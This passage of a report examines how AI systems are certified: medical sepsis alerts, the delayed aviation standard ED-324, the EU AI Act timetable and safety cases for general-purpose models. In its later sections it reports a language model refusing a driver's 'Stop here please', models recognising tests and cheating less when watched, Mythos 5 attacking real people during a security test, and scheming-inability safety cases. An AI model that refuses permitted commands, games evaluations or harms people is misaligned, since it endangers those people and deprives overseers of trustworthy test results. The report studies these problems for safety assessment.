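*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022), a randomised trial in an emergency department, however, found that the alerts helped. Patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the warnings, compared with 3.0 hours when they did not. Emergency departments differ from hospital wards, and the pharmacists may have contributed much of the benefit. The trial tested the model and staff together, as the good-practice principles recommend, while the Michigan study tested the model's scores.

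The model's behaviour also changed when the mix of patients changed. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent across 24 hospitals, according to another 2021 paper by Wong and colleagues. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. But nurses and doctors had to respond to them at an especially busy time, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

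Epic redesigned its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch between the patients the model learned from and those it is used on. But it also gives each hospital a different model, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at another. A small hospital may also have too few sepsis cases to test its own version properly.

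## The unfinished aviation standard and the EU AI Act

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee of people from industry, regulators and universities to write a standard for machine learning in aircraft. The standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still unfinished. It should cover trained models as DO-178C covers ordinary software. Companies also need technical standards to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, and most of those standards are late too.

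### Seven years of drafting

The committee began with the Statement of Concerns, its report on where existing standards fall short. The report was due within six months, according to *WG-114*, EUROCAE's page on the committee's work. The committee published it in April 2021 and a taxonomy of terms in December 2024.

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a presentation to the FAA in August, describes the standard's seventh draft. SAE's first ballot had ended in April and produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE had just opened a 45-day consultation. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

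In early December 2026, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft. The target date was now 31 December, and the committee's next meeting was on 7 December. Even after publication, the standard would have no official standing until the FAA and EASA each recognised it as a means of compliance, as both did with DO-178C.

### What the first issue covers

The standard's first issue covers models that developers train by supervised learning and then freeze. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and to ground systems for air traffic control. The highest level it covers is DAL C. Developers still do the usual hazard assessment first, and they cannot use the standard if the result is DAL A or B, as it would be for most models whose failure could kill someone.

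The standard adds a layer between the guidelines for whole systems and those for software and hardware, and uses a W-shaped process like EASA's. Engineers still implement the trained model under DO-178C or the equivalent hardware standard, neither of which changes. The standard requires more work from the developer when a failure would have worse effects.

The first issue leaves out information security and human factors. Omitting human factors is awkward because many low-level systems only give advice and rely on a pilot to notice when it is wrong. EUROCAE lists separate reports on both subjects, also due at the end of 2026. Three more reports are due by 30 June 2027: supporting information, a gap analysis for reinforcement learning, and a set of use cases. The committee had planned the use cases for the second quarter of 2026. Because of the later date, developers may have to work with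 the standard for months before they see how it applies to a real system. A second issue will cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

### Evidence about the process and evidence about the model

Regulators take part in the committee, but they want different things from the standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will recognise it only if it serves both aircraft and air traffic management, covers model development from end to end, and reflects a wide range of industry practice. EASA also needs the standard soon to support its own rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the agency explains that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" (EASA, 2026).

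The FAA wants the standard to put more weight on the finished model. In meetings with industry, it has described six characteristics of a trained model. Applicants would set requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them. The table applies the six characteristics to the small fuel network from earlier, which fits its training examples perfectly but outputs 600 kilograms at a height of 30 centimetres, when the tank holds 300.

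| Characteristic | Meaning | In the fuel network | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the modelling data | No error on any training example | Errors between the examples |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | The 600 kilograms at 30 centimetres counts as intended | Wrong outputs inside the ODD |
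| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | 3 kilograms on average, if 1 percent of readings come at 30 centimetres and the network is right on the rest | Rare but dangerous errors |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | If 300 random tests find no large error, the rate of large errors is below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence | Conditions that the tests did not sample |
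| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly | 40 kilograms per centimetre from 20 to 30 centimetres, and zero above that | Outputs that are steady but wrong |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | No examples between 20 and 60 centimetres, or above 60 | Conditions nobody listed, such as fuel temperature |

The definition of unintended behaviour is the strangest of the six. Engineers at AVSI worried about harmful behaviour that no requirement specified, which can occur inside or outside the ODD. The FAA's definition covers only behaviour outside it. An applicant who looked for unintended behaviour only there would miss the fault at 30 centimetres, which lies inside the ODD, and would have to find it as an error instead.

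A limit on sensitivity could also be falsely reassuring. The fuel network's estimate never changes above 30 centimetres, so the network looks perfectly stable there. An engineer who knows that every centimetre should add 10 kilograms will see the error, but nobody can say how much the output should change with each pixel of a camera image.

Data completeness shows the fault most directly. It is a property of the data rather than of the finished model, so the FAA's own list includes some evidence about development. Test results can also mislead an evaluator who does not know where the test data came from. Daedalean's runway network did far better on random pictures from its training flights than on new runways. An evaluator who had only the network and the better result could not tell that the test was easy, but the data records would show it.

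Process evidence has a different weakness, which is that a team can complete every step and still build a bad model. For example, if nobody lists fuel temperature among the operating conditions, data from a cool hangar will meet the data requirements and reviewers will find no errors. DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but decades of safe flights support it. ED-324 has no such record, so the FAA has good reason to ask for direct evidence about the model.

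In practice the two positions overlap. The draft standard requires developers to verify the trained model, and its committee told the FAA that the standard is performance-based. Collins Aerospace gave the FAA details of its training data and process as well as test results. But even a difference of emphasis matters if a company has to prepare one set of evidence for the FAA and another for EASA. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, warn that duplicate certification would probably cost too much for companies to use machine learning at all. Their employers would pay those costs, so they may overstate the danger. They suggest running joint pilot projects and using the existing US-EU safety agreement so that each authority accepts the other's findings.

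### EASA's own rules

EASA published a concept paper on machine learning in 2021 and a second issue in March 2024, without waiting for the committee to finish its standard. The papers are guidance rather than law, and list the objectives EASA expects applicants to meet. EASA applies these objectives to early projects through special conditions. For now it accepts only supervised learning that takes place before the system enters service, and it does not accept machine learning at DAL A or B.

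The papers also sort AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems make decisions or take actions under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from the DAL, so a Level 1 system that helps a pilot find the runway could do far more harm than a Level 2 system that adjusts the cabin temperature.

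EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, and is the last concept paper planned under the agency's current roadmap. EASA is writing guidance on reinforcement learning a year before the committee's gap analysis of it is due.

To turn guidance into regulation, EASA published NPA 2025-07 on 10 November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness to ground handling. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in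 2026 and connect the general specifications to the existing aviation rules. EASA's paper from September 2026 lists the agency's recent work but does not mention a second proposal.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, reports EASA's account of what the first proposal would require. Organisations would have to define the operational domain, show that their data represent it, and keep the training, validation and test sets independent. Once the system was in use, they would have to measure its performance, look for deviations and keep traceable records. Models could not learn during operation, so any update would go through a controlled change process.

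The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that systems whose processing people cannot understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken strictly, this would exclude almost every large neural network. EASA's concept papers are less strict, and the applicant adds other safety measures where nobody can fully explain a model. The association also wants humans to remain the only decision-makers, which would leave little room for Level 2.

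### How the AI Act reaches an aircraft

The AI Act's main duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are intended for uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification. Others are safety components of products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control data quality, keep documentation and make human oversight possible. Their systems must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose, but the Act sets no numerical thresholds.

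Annex I has two parts. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, the requirements apply directly. Aircraft and cars are in Section B, where lawmakers have to build the requirements into the rules for each industry. For a network that guides an aircraft to a runway, a requirement such as robustness would pass through several stages:

1. The AI Act states the requirement in general terms.
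2. Article 108 of the Act obliges the European Commission to take it into account when adopting aviation rules.
3. EASA drafts specifications that say what robustness means for an aviation system.
4. EASA publishes acceptable means of compliance, which describe ways to meet the specifications.
5. A standard such as ED-324 can supply the engineering detail.

If one stage is missing, the company has a duty but no agreed way to show it has met that duty. The first issue of ED-324 would leave such a gap because it omits human factors and information security, while the Act requires human oversight and cybersecurity.

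The EU amended the Act in 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an online commentary on the amending law, explains that the Commission's duty under Article 108 now extends to seven more articles of the EU's main aviation regulation. But the aviation rules have no firm date. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), say only that the laws for Section B products will incorporate the requirements "in due course".

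### What a harmonised standard does

For products and uses that the Act covers directly, the missing engineering detail should come from harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them, then publishes references to the finished standards in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows such a standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

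Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses another method must show that it satisfies the law. Suppose a company tests a medical model on 300 patients. If a harmonised standard called for at least 250, an assessor would start by presuming that the test was large enough. Without a standard, the company would have to justify its choice of 300, and assessors might disagree about whether that was enough. The presumption has legal force, but it does not prove that the model is safe. If 250 patients are too few, every company that relies on the standard's minimum will make the same mistake.

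The standards are well behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a revised one in August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was ready.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first published standard supporting the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published a reference to it. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) says it supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Companies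 can therefore use the standard to show that they have sound procedures for developing and testing AI, but not that a particular model is accurate or robust. The other standards were still in development.

### The moving deadlines

Under the original Act, the high-risk requirements would have applied from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to the products in Annex I. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed a delay that would have linked the start of the requirements to the availability of standards or other support. The Commission argued that applying the requirements without standards would raise companies' costs and slow innovation. EU countries were also late in naming the authorities and assessment bodies that would enforce the Act.

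The final law dropped the link to standards and set fixed dates.

| Systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first of the old deadlines.

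A fixed date lets companies plan and puts pressure on the standards bodies, unlike a date that depends on when the standards are finished. But the new deadlines could also arrive before the standards do. The law requires the Commission to have standards and other support ready in time, but the standards were not ready by the Commission's earlier deadlines.

The law also defines safety components more precisely. It excludes systems used only for convenience or to optimise performance, unless their failure would endanger people. Collins's cruise-level function would probably be excluded, but a network that guides an aircraft to a runway would count as a safety component. Lawmakers also moved the whole machinery sector from Section A to Section B, so the Commission now has to write the AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

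### Why the rules are late

Part of the delay comes from the way committees work. The aviation committee had to deal with 1,800 comments in the 11 months between the two planned ballots, or nearly eight every working day. It also needs agreement from two standards organisations and, eventually, two regulators. According to Longterm Wiki, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to shorten their procedure. These let them publish a draft directly after a successful public enquiry, with the aim of delivering their standards by the end of 2026.

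Other gaps exist because the science is missing. The committee has not agreed on DAL A and B because there is no accepted way to show that a large network is free of dangerous unintended behaviour. At lower levels, engineers still struggle to show that a set of images represents the conditions of use. But missing science does not explain every delay. Companies have used quality management standards for decades, yet EN 18286, which is one of these standards, appeared 15 months after the original deadline.

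The technology has also changed while the committee has been working. When the committee formed in 2019, large language models had little practical use. By September 2026, EASA was including them in its annual AI conference, along with reinforcement learning. The committee has limited the first issue to frozen, supervised models so that it doesn't have to cover every new technique. This should keep the standard useful for those models, but companies with other kinds of AI will have to wait for a later issue.

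Disputes over scope add to these difficulties. The committee would have had less to agree on if it had covered only aircraft, but EASA insists on including air traffic management. The dispute over the AI Act was about which products needed the rules and which industries could have their own. These disputes are about who should carry the burden of proof, so better test methods would not settle them.

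### Waiting or publishing early

A standard written too early can require the wrong evidence. If a standard had adopted neuron coverage in 2020, developers might still be running tests that reveal little, and an assessor might have accepted a bad network because of its high score. The FAA's project-by-project approach avoids this risk because a mistake in one issue paper does not bind the whole industry.

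Early rules also cost money if companies have to guess what they mean. The Commission estimated that its whole package of amendments, which includes measures other than the delay, would save 297 to 433 million euros. But a delay is useful only if somebody uses the time to improve the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and that the EU gained time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

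The argument for publishing a standard early is that engineers find its faults by using it. DO-178 has been revised three times. ISO marked its automotive AI specification for revision 14 months after publishing it, and in the meantime people could look for gaps by trying it on examples such as the stop-sign detector. A draft that few people have used gets much less criticism.

The effect of a missing standard also depends on whether products can be used without it. An aircraft maker needs approval before it can use a new system, so without a standard it has to agree with the regulator case by case on what evidence is needed, or leave the system out. Passengers may go without a useful safety feature, but they are not exposed to an unassessed system. With the AI Act, the EU instead postponed the high-risk requirements because the standards were not ready. Companies can sell many of the systems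 in Annex III during the extra 16 months without meeting those requirements, although other laws still apply.

Some of those systems will stay exempt for longer. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the requirements take effect, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company might therefore avoid retraining a system that performs poorly, because retraining could count as a significant change and bring the system under the full requirements.

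Limiting the first issue of the aviation standard to DAL C seems a sensible compromise. A mistake in the standard would matter, but the systems it covers should not be able to cause a crash by themselves. It would also give the FAA and EASA the same projects to compare, so they could see whether evidence about the process or about the model reveals more faults. Publishing early for DAL A and B would achieve much less, because nobody has yet agreed what evidence would be sufficient.

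## General-purpose models: certification without a fixed purpose

The first issue of the aviation standard will cover frozen models trained for one task, but large language models have no single task. Developers train them to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, and then to follow instructions. The same model can answer medical questions, write software or plan a journey. If developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a command line, it can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps with little supervision.

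### The assumptions that fail

Engineers could ask what would happen if the low-fuel warning failed to go off, because they knew what it was for. The developer of a general-purpose model does not know what people will use it for. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual context as widespread deployment, in which many users interact with the system in an open-ended way. An ODD for such a system would have to cover nearly anything a person might type, so nobody can say whether a set of test questions is representative of that domain.

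Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They cannot trace these abilities to requirements, because nobody specified them in advance. The model's behaviour also depends on its prompt, the documents it retrieves and the tools it can use. A company that uses five prompts, four sets of tools and three versions of a model has 60 possible configurations, and testing one may reveal little about the others.

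Most companies that build products on these models get them from a supplier, who can change the model without asking. The FDA's change control plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes to its own device, but a manufacturer using a supplier's model may not know when the model has changed. The manufacturer can pay for a fixed version, but only while the supplier keeps it running.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, the 2026 study of language models in cars, describes this as a split between upstream and downstream assurance. The upstream supplier controls the data and training but knows nothing about the car, while the downstream carmaker knows the car but cannot inspect the training data or make precise changes to the model. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a developer to give evidence about the data, the training and the car, and neither company has all of it.

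### A language model that takes driving commands

The researchers tested Talk2Drive, an open-source program that lets a driver control a car by voice. A speech recogniser turns the driver's words into text, and a language model uses the text to pick a script, such as "stop" or "change lane left", which the car carries out. The researchers spoke 30 commands to each of four models, ten each for motorways, intersections and parking. Newer models have since replaced all four.

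| Model | Average delay (seconds) | Longest delay (seconds) | Distance covered in the longest delay at 70 mph | Agreement with simple keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 | 4.6 | 144 metres | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 142 metres | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 164 metres | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | More than 17.5 | 105 | 3.3 kilometres | 63% |

The last column does not measure correctness, because the keyword rules are crude. For example, they map "Please speed up" to a lane change to the left. The comparison between models is also rough, because the researchers spoke the commands again for each model and the speech recogniser made different mistakes each time.

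Some of those mistakes were serious. When the driver said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the recogniser returned no text in the Claude run, and the model chose to change lanes to the left. In another run, the recogniser turned a request to leave a car park into Welsh, and GPT-5.2 still picked the right script. A tester who checked only the final action would count the second run as a success, although a safe system should probably have asked the driver to repeat the command.

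In the most striking failure, the driver said "Stop here please" and GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with that request. Suppliers train models to refuse harmful requests, and refusing too much is a minor annoyance in a chatbot but can cause a crash in a car. The other three models stopped, but one successful trial each is very weak evidence that they would do so reliably. The researchers present their results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do.

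They then tried to write a safety argument for one hazard, late steering. They considered two possible causes, a slow response (covered by ISO 21448) and poor value alignment (covered by ISO/PAS 8800). The standard defines value alignment as behaviour that matches human values and what people expect of the system.

| Part of the argument | What the carmaker has to show | Why it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
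| Choosing a model | The model is suitable both in general and for this car | Hardly anyone has tested methods for judging alignment in cars |
| Evaluating and adapting it | The model turns commands into the right actions | All the models made errors, so the carmaker would have to train the model further |
| Guardrails | A monitor catches wrong actions | Nobody has worked out how the monitor would operate |
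| Response time | Hardware, model choice and continued testing keep delays short enough | Most of the models were too slow for safe steering |

ISO/PAS 8800 suggests several methods for alignment, but some are impractical for the carmaker. Reward modelling, in which developers train a model on judgements of its answers, takes a lot of resources and is generally the supplier's job. The carmaker can write instructions into the prompt, which takes few resources, but this safety measure works only if the model follows the instructions.

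Faster models could fix the delays, but the missing monitor is a harder problem. The battery monitor described earlier needs only voltage and temperature, whereas a monitor for this system would have to determine whether a lane change is sensible at that moment. The command to stop is simpler to handle because the keyword rules got it right, so ordinary software could recognise "stop" and act on it without using the language model.

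### When the model recognises a test

Relying on test results means assuming that a system behaves the same way in use. Unlike a stop-sign detector, a language model may be able to distinguish a test from real use, because tests often contain artificial situations or wording.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of runs in one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

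This does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, or even that it can tell tests from real use. If it also suspected a test in 96 percent of real conversations, it would not be able to tell the two apart. The suspicion matters for safety to the extent that it changes the model's behaviour.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10, or about 1.4 percent. If it suspects a test in only 20 percent of real use, the true rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 percent. More tests of the same kind will not reveal the gap between these rates. Testers could look only at runs in which the model does not suspect a test, but 1,000 test runs contain just 40 of those. By the rule of three, 40 such runs without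 a failure show only that the failure rate in runs of that kind is below 7.5 percent.

Telling a model that a task is a test seems to affect some models much more than others. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task that tempted them to take a shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut the rate from 34 to 7 percent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The results are tentative and come from a few days' work, and the comparison covers only one environment.

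In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues found that 24 of 37 smaller open models could distinguish test transcripts from real ones better than chance. In a related experiment with 35 models, the average model complied with 18 percent of harmful requests. This fell to 13 percent when the prompt mentioned a grader, and to 12 percent when it described the situation as real. Nayan and colleagues warn that test scores can make a model look safer than it is, but on average these models were slightly more cautious when told the situation was real than when told about a grader. Evaluators therefore need to measure the direction of the effect for each model.

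*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, Anthropic found internal signs that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether those choices became safer or by how much.

During an AISI security test in July 2026, the earlier model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often concluded from faulty reasoning that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem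 even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

A good test result is harder to interpret when the model may have known it was being tested. Apollo Research (2026) wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal workings, partly so that they can alter its internal signals during a test to counter this awareness. But making models suspect a test less often may not be enough. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models frame their suspicions in different ways, which affect behaviour differently.

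### What stands in for certification

No authority certifies general-purpose models as safe. Several other arrangements do part of the job.

| Arrangement | Who judges | Against what | Can anyone refuse release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | The developer | Thresholds the developer chose | Only the developer |
| Safety case or risk report | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | The claims in the document | Only the developer |
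| British government testing | AISI | No required pass mark | No, and the developer can skip the test |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The duties in the Act | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict a model afterwards |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | State authorities, and auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Duties such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents | No licence is needed |
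| White House commitments | An auditor hired by each company | Internal standards that are not yet due | No, the commitments are voluntary |

In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous abilities, tests for them and states what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind's framework sets critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend). If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes the models it develops before the next regular test are also below the critical level. This saves work but is risky when models improve quickly.

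A safety case turns such tests into an explicit argument. Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, offer a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Developers identify how an attack could happen, choose test tasks that stand in for it, decide how to run the tests and connect the results to the main claim. An invented example shows how this works:

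1. **Claim:** the model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyberattacks.
2. **Risk model:** an attacker with little skill uses it to break into company networks.
3. **Proxy task:** the model tries to break into 60 practice networks.
4. **Setting:** testers give it the tools and the time that such an attacker would have.
5. **Result:** it fails on all 60.

If the 60 trials are independent, the model's success rate on networks like these is below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. Even a much lower rate could matter, because an attacker can try thousands of networks. At 1 percent, 1,000 attempts would produce about ten break-ins. The developer therefore has to decide how many attempts to allow for, and to show that real networks are no easier than the practice ones. The argument also holds only while the model remains unable to carry out such attacks. A developer whose model has attempted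 a real attack, as Mythos 5 did, would have to base its argument on safeguards instead.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this type for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both enough awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human expert, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case that took about four person-months.

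The reviewers praised the company for publishing an unusually clear argument, but found that basic parts were missing. The case did not define severe harm. It left unclear whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google. The reviewers also could not establish whether the company had used the case to decide on release.

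The reviewers also disputed the central premise that causing serious harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. A misaligned model with the same access might need only one harmful change that looked like a mistake, so the example is relevant even if Google DeepMind's case concerned deliberate harm rather than accidents. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini performed poorly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use.

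Anthropic's equivalent is its *Risk Report* (2026), which makes eight main claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation it lists is that test awareness may be more common than the company believes. The research organisation METR has reviewed some of Anthropic's earlier reports. Such reviews and government testing in Britain both depend on the developer's cooperation. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released this model without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so.

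Article 53 of the AI Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models to document them and to tell companies that build on them what they need to know about the models' abilities and limits. This would help a carmaker, though documentation can't replace access to the model. Article 55 also requires suppliers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine suppliers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

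The American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that sets lenient thresholds can comply more easily than one that sets strict thresholds. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

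Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By then, each company will also form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. The companies' minimum internal standards for those controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to audit against. The agreement sets no date for finishing the audits. An auditor who found a serious problem would have to persuade the company to delay a release.

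### Certify the product, the model or the company?

Product certification works best if someone narrows the model's task first. For example, a carmaker can limit a voice assistant to a short list of commands, fix the model's version and surround it with ordinary software. An assessor then has a specific function and operating conditions to examine.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues show what such an argument might look like for a government system in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers of tenders. Nobody knows the correct score for a tender, so the researchers compared the new arrangement with the old one. On 200 invented tenders, two humans were inconsistent 3.0 percent of the time, and a human and the model 2.8 percent, both below the limit of 5 percent. The researchers conclude that the government can safely adopt the system.

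The evidence is thinner than that conclusion suggests. If each tender counts as one trial, the difference is less than half a tender. The limit would also have allowed the model to do noticeably worse than the second human. Agreement does not establish accuracy either, since a human and a model can make the same mistake. Still, because the claim is narrow, an assessor can see these weaknesses and could ask for a larger test.

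Product certification does not cover harm before there is a product. Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, was about a model that its own staff use, where the danger might be sabotage of the company's software or research. Product certification also does little about criminals misusing a general chatbot, because the chatbot has no narrow purpose to assess. For these risks, somebody has to assess the model itself or the company that runs it.

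Barrett and colleagues argue that tests of a model alone cannot justify a high-stakes release. They also want evidence about the developer's processes and organisation, which aviation, carmaking, nuclear power and medicine already require. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) similarly stress that in safety-critical industries a safety case runs from the start of development until the system is retired. Uber's lack of a safety plan before the Tempe crash supports this view. But, as with the aviation standard, evidence about procedures cannot replace tests of the model.

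Frequent releases are a practical reason to assess companies as well as their models. Barrett and colleagues needed three months for one round of review, with six people working about a day a week. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about two months after Mythos 5.1. A certifier who started from scratch with each model would still be examining one version when the next came out. An auditor who already knew the company's tests and procedures could concentrate on what had changed.

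## What a complete set of guidelines would contain

Existing guidelines describe in some detail what evidence developers should collect, but seldom specify how much is enough. Agogino and colleagues sort the evidence for a trained aircraft component into six groups: operating context, requirements, data, performance, architecture and verification. They do not specify how much evidence a more dangerous system needs, but planned to address this in a later revision.

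The National Academies committee followed the V-model and proposed changes at each stage. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, published a technical report in 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, on using AI in safety functions in all industries. According to the National Academies, it identifies the main attributes and challenges. Its planned successor, TS 22440, is supposed to add requirements and validation methods, but it was still a draft when the committee reported in 2025.

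### The contents list

The table combines these works with the cases in earlier sections. In the last column, "accepted" means an authority or a standard in force already relies on a method. "Partial" means that methods exist only for some systems, or that nobody has agreed how much evidence they should produce.

| Item | What the developer must show | What would be enough | Method as of December 2026 |
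|---|---|---|---|
| Intended function and ODD | What the system is for and when it may run | A list of every condition that could change the output | Partial: feasible for a few measured inputs, but not for camera images |
| Hazard analysis | The harm each wrong output could do, even if nothing has broken | A safeguard or a tolerable rate for every dangerous error | Partial: analysts can miss errors that nobody expects |
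| Measurable requirements | Error limits that follow from the system's safety target | A model that only just meets the limits still leaves the system safe | Missing: there are only first attempts |
| Data | The data match the conditions of use, and the labels are right | Enough independent examples of every condition that matters | Partial: no agreed measure of representativeness |
| Training records and tools | Which data, settings and software produced the model | Another team can retrace every step | Partial: version control works, but the rules for tools fit badly |
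| Verification of the model | The model meets its requirements and does nothing else that is harmful | Proof over the whole input range, or enough independent tests for the error limit | Partial: feasible for small networks, missing for large ones |
| Transfer to the target hardware | The converted model behaves like the trained one | The same results, within a stated tolerance and time limit | Accepted: engineers repeat the tests on the final computer |
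| Architecture and fallback | Another part of the system catches dangerous errors | A known detection rate, and a fallback that works in time | Partial: works best where physical limits are easy to check |
| Human role | People can notice errors and correct them in time | Trials with typical users, including distracted ones | Partial: the first aviation standard leaves this out |
| Security | Attackers cannot cause harm through the data, the model or its inputs | Resistance to a stated list of attacks | Partial: ordinary security helps, but altered inputs still fool models |
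| Release decision | Someone independent has accepted the argument and its remaining doubts | Criteria fixed before testing, and the power to refuse | Accepted for aircraft, missing for general-purpose models |
| Monitoring | Performance in use stays within the limits | Enough checked cases to reveal a drop before it does much harm | Partial: often nobody knows the right answers |
| Change control | A new version is at least as safe as the original | Tests against both the original and the latest version | Accepted for planned changes to American medical devices, partial elsewhere |
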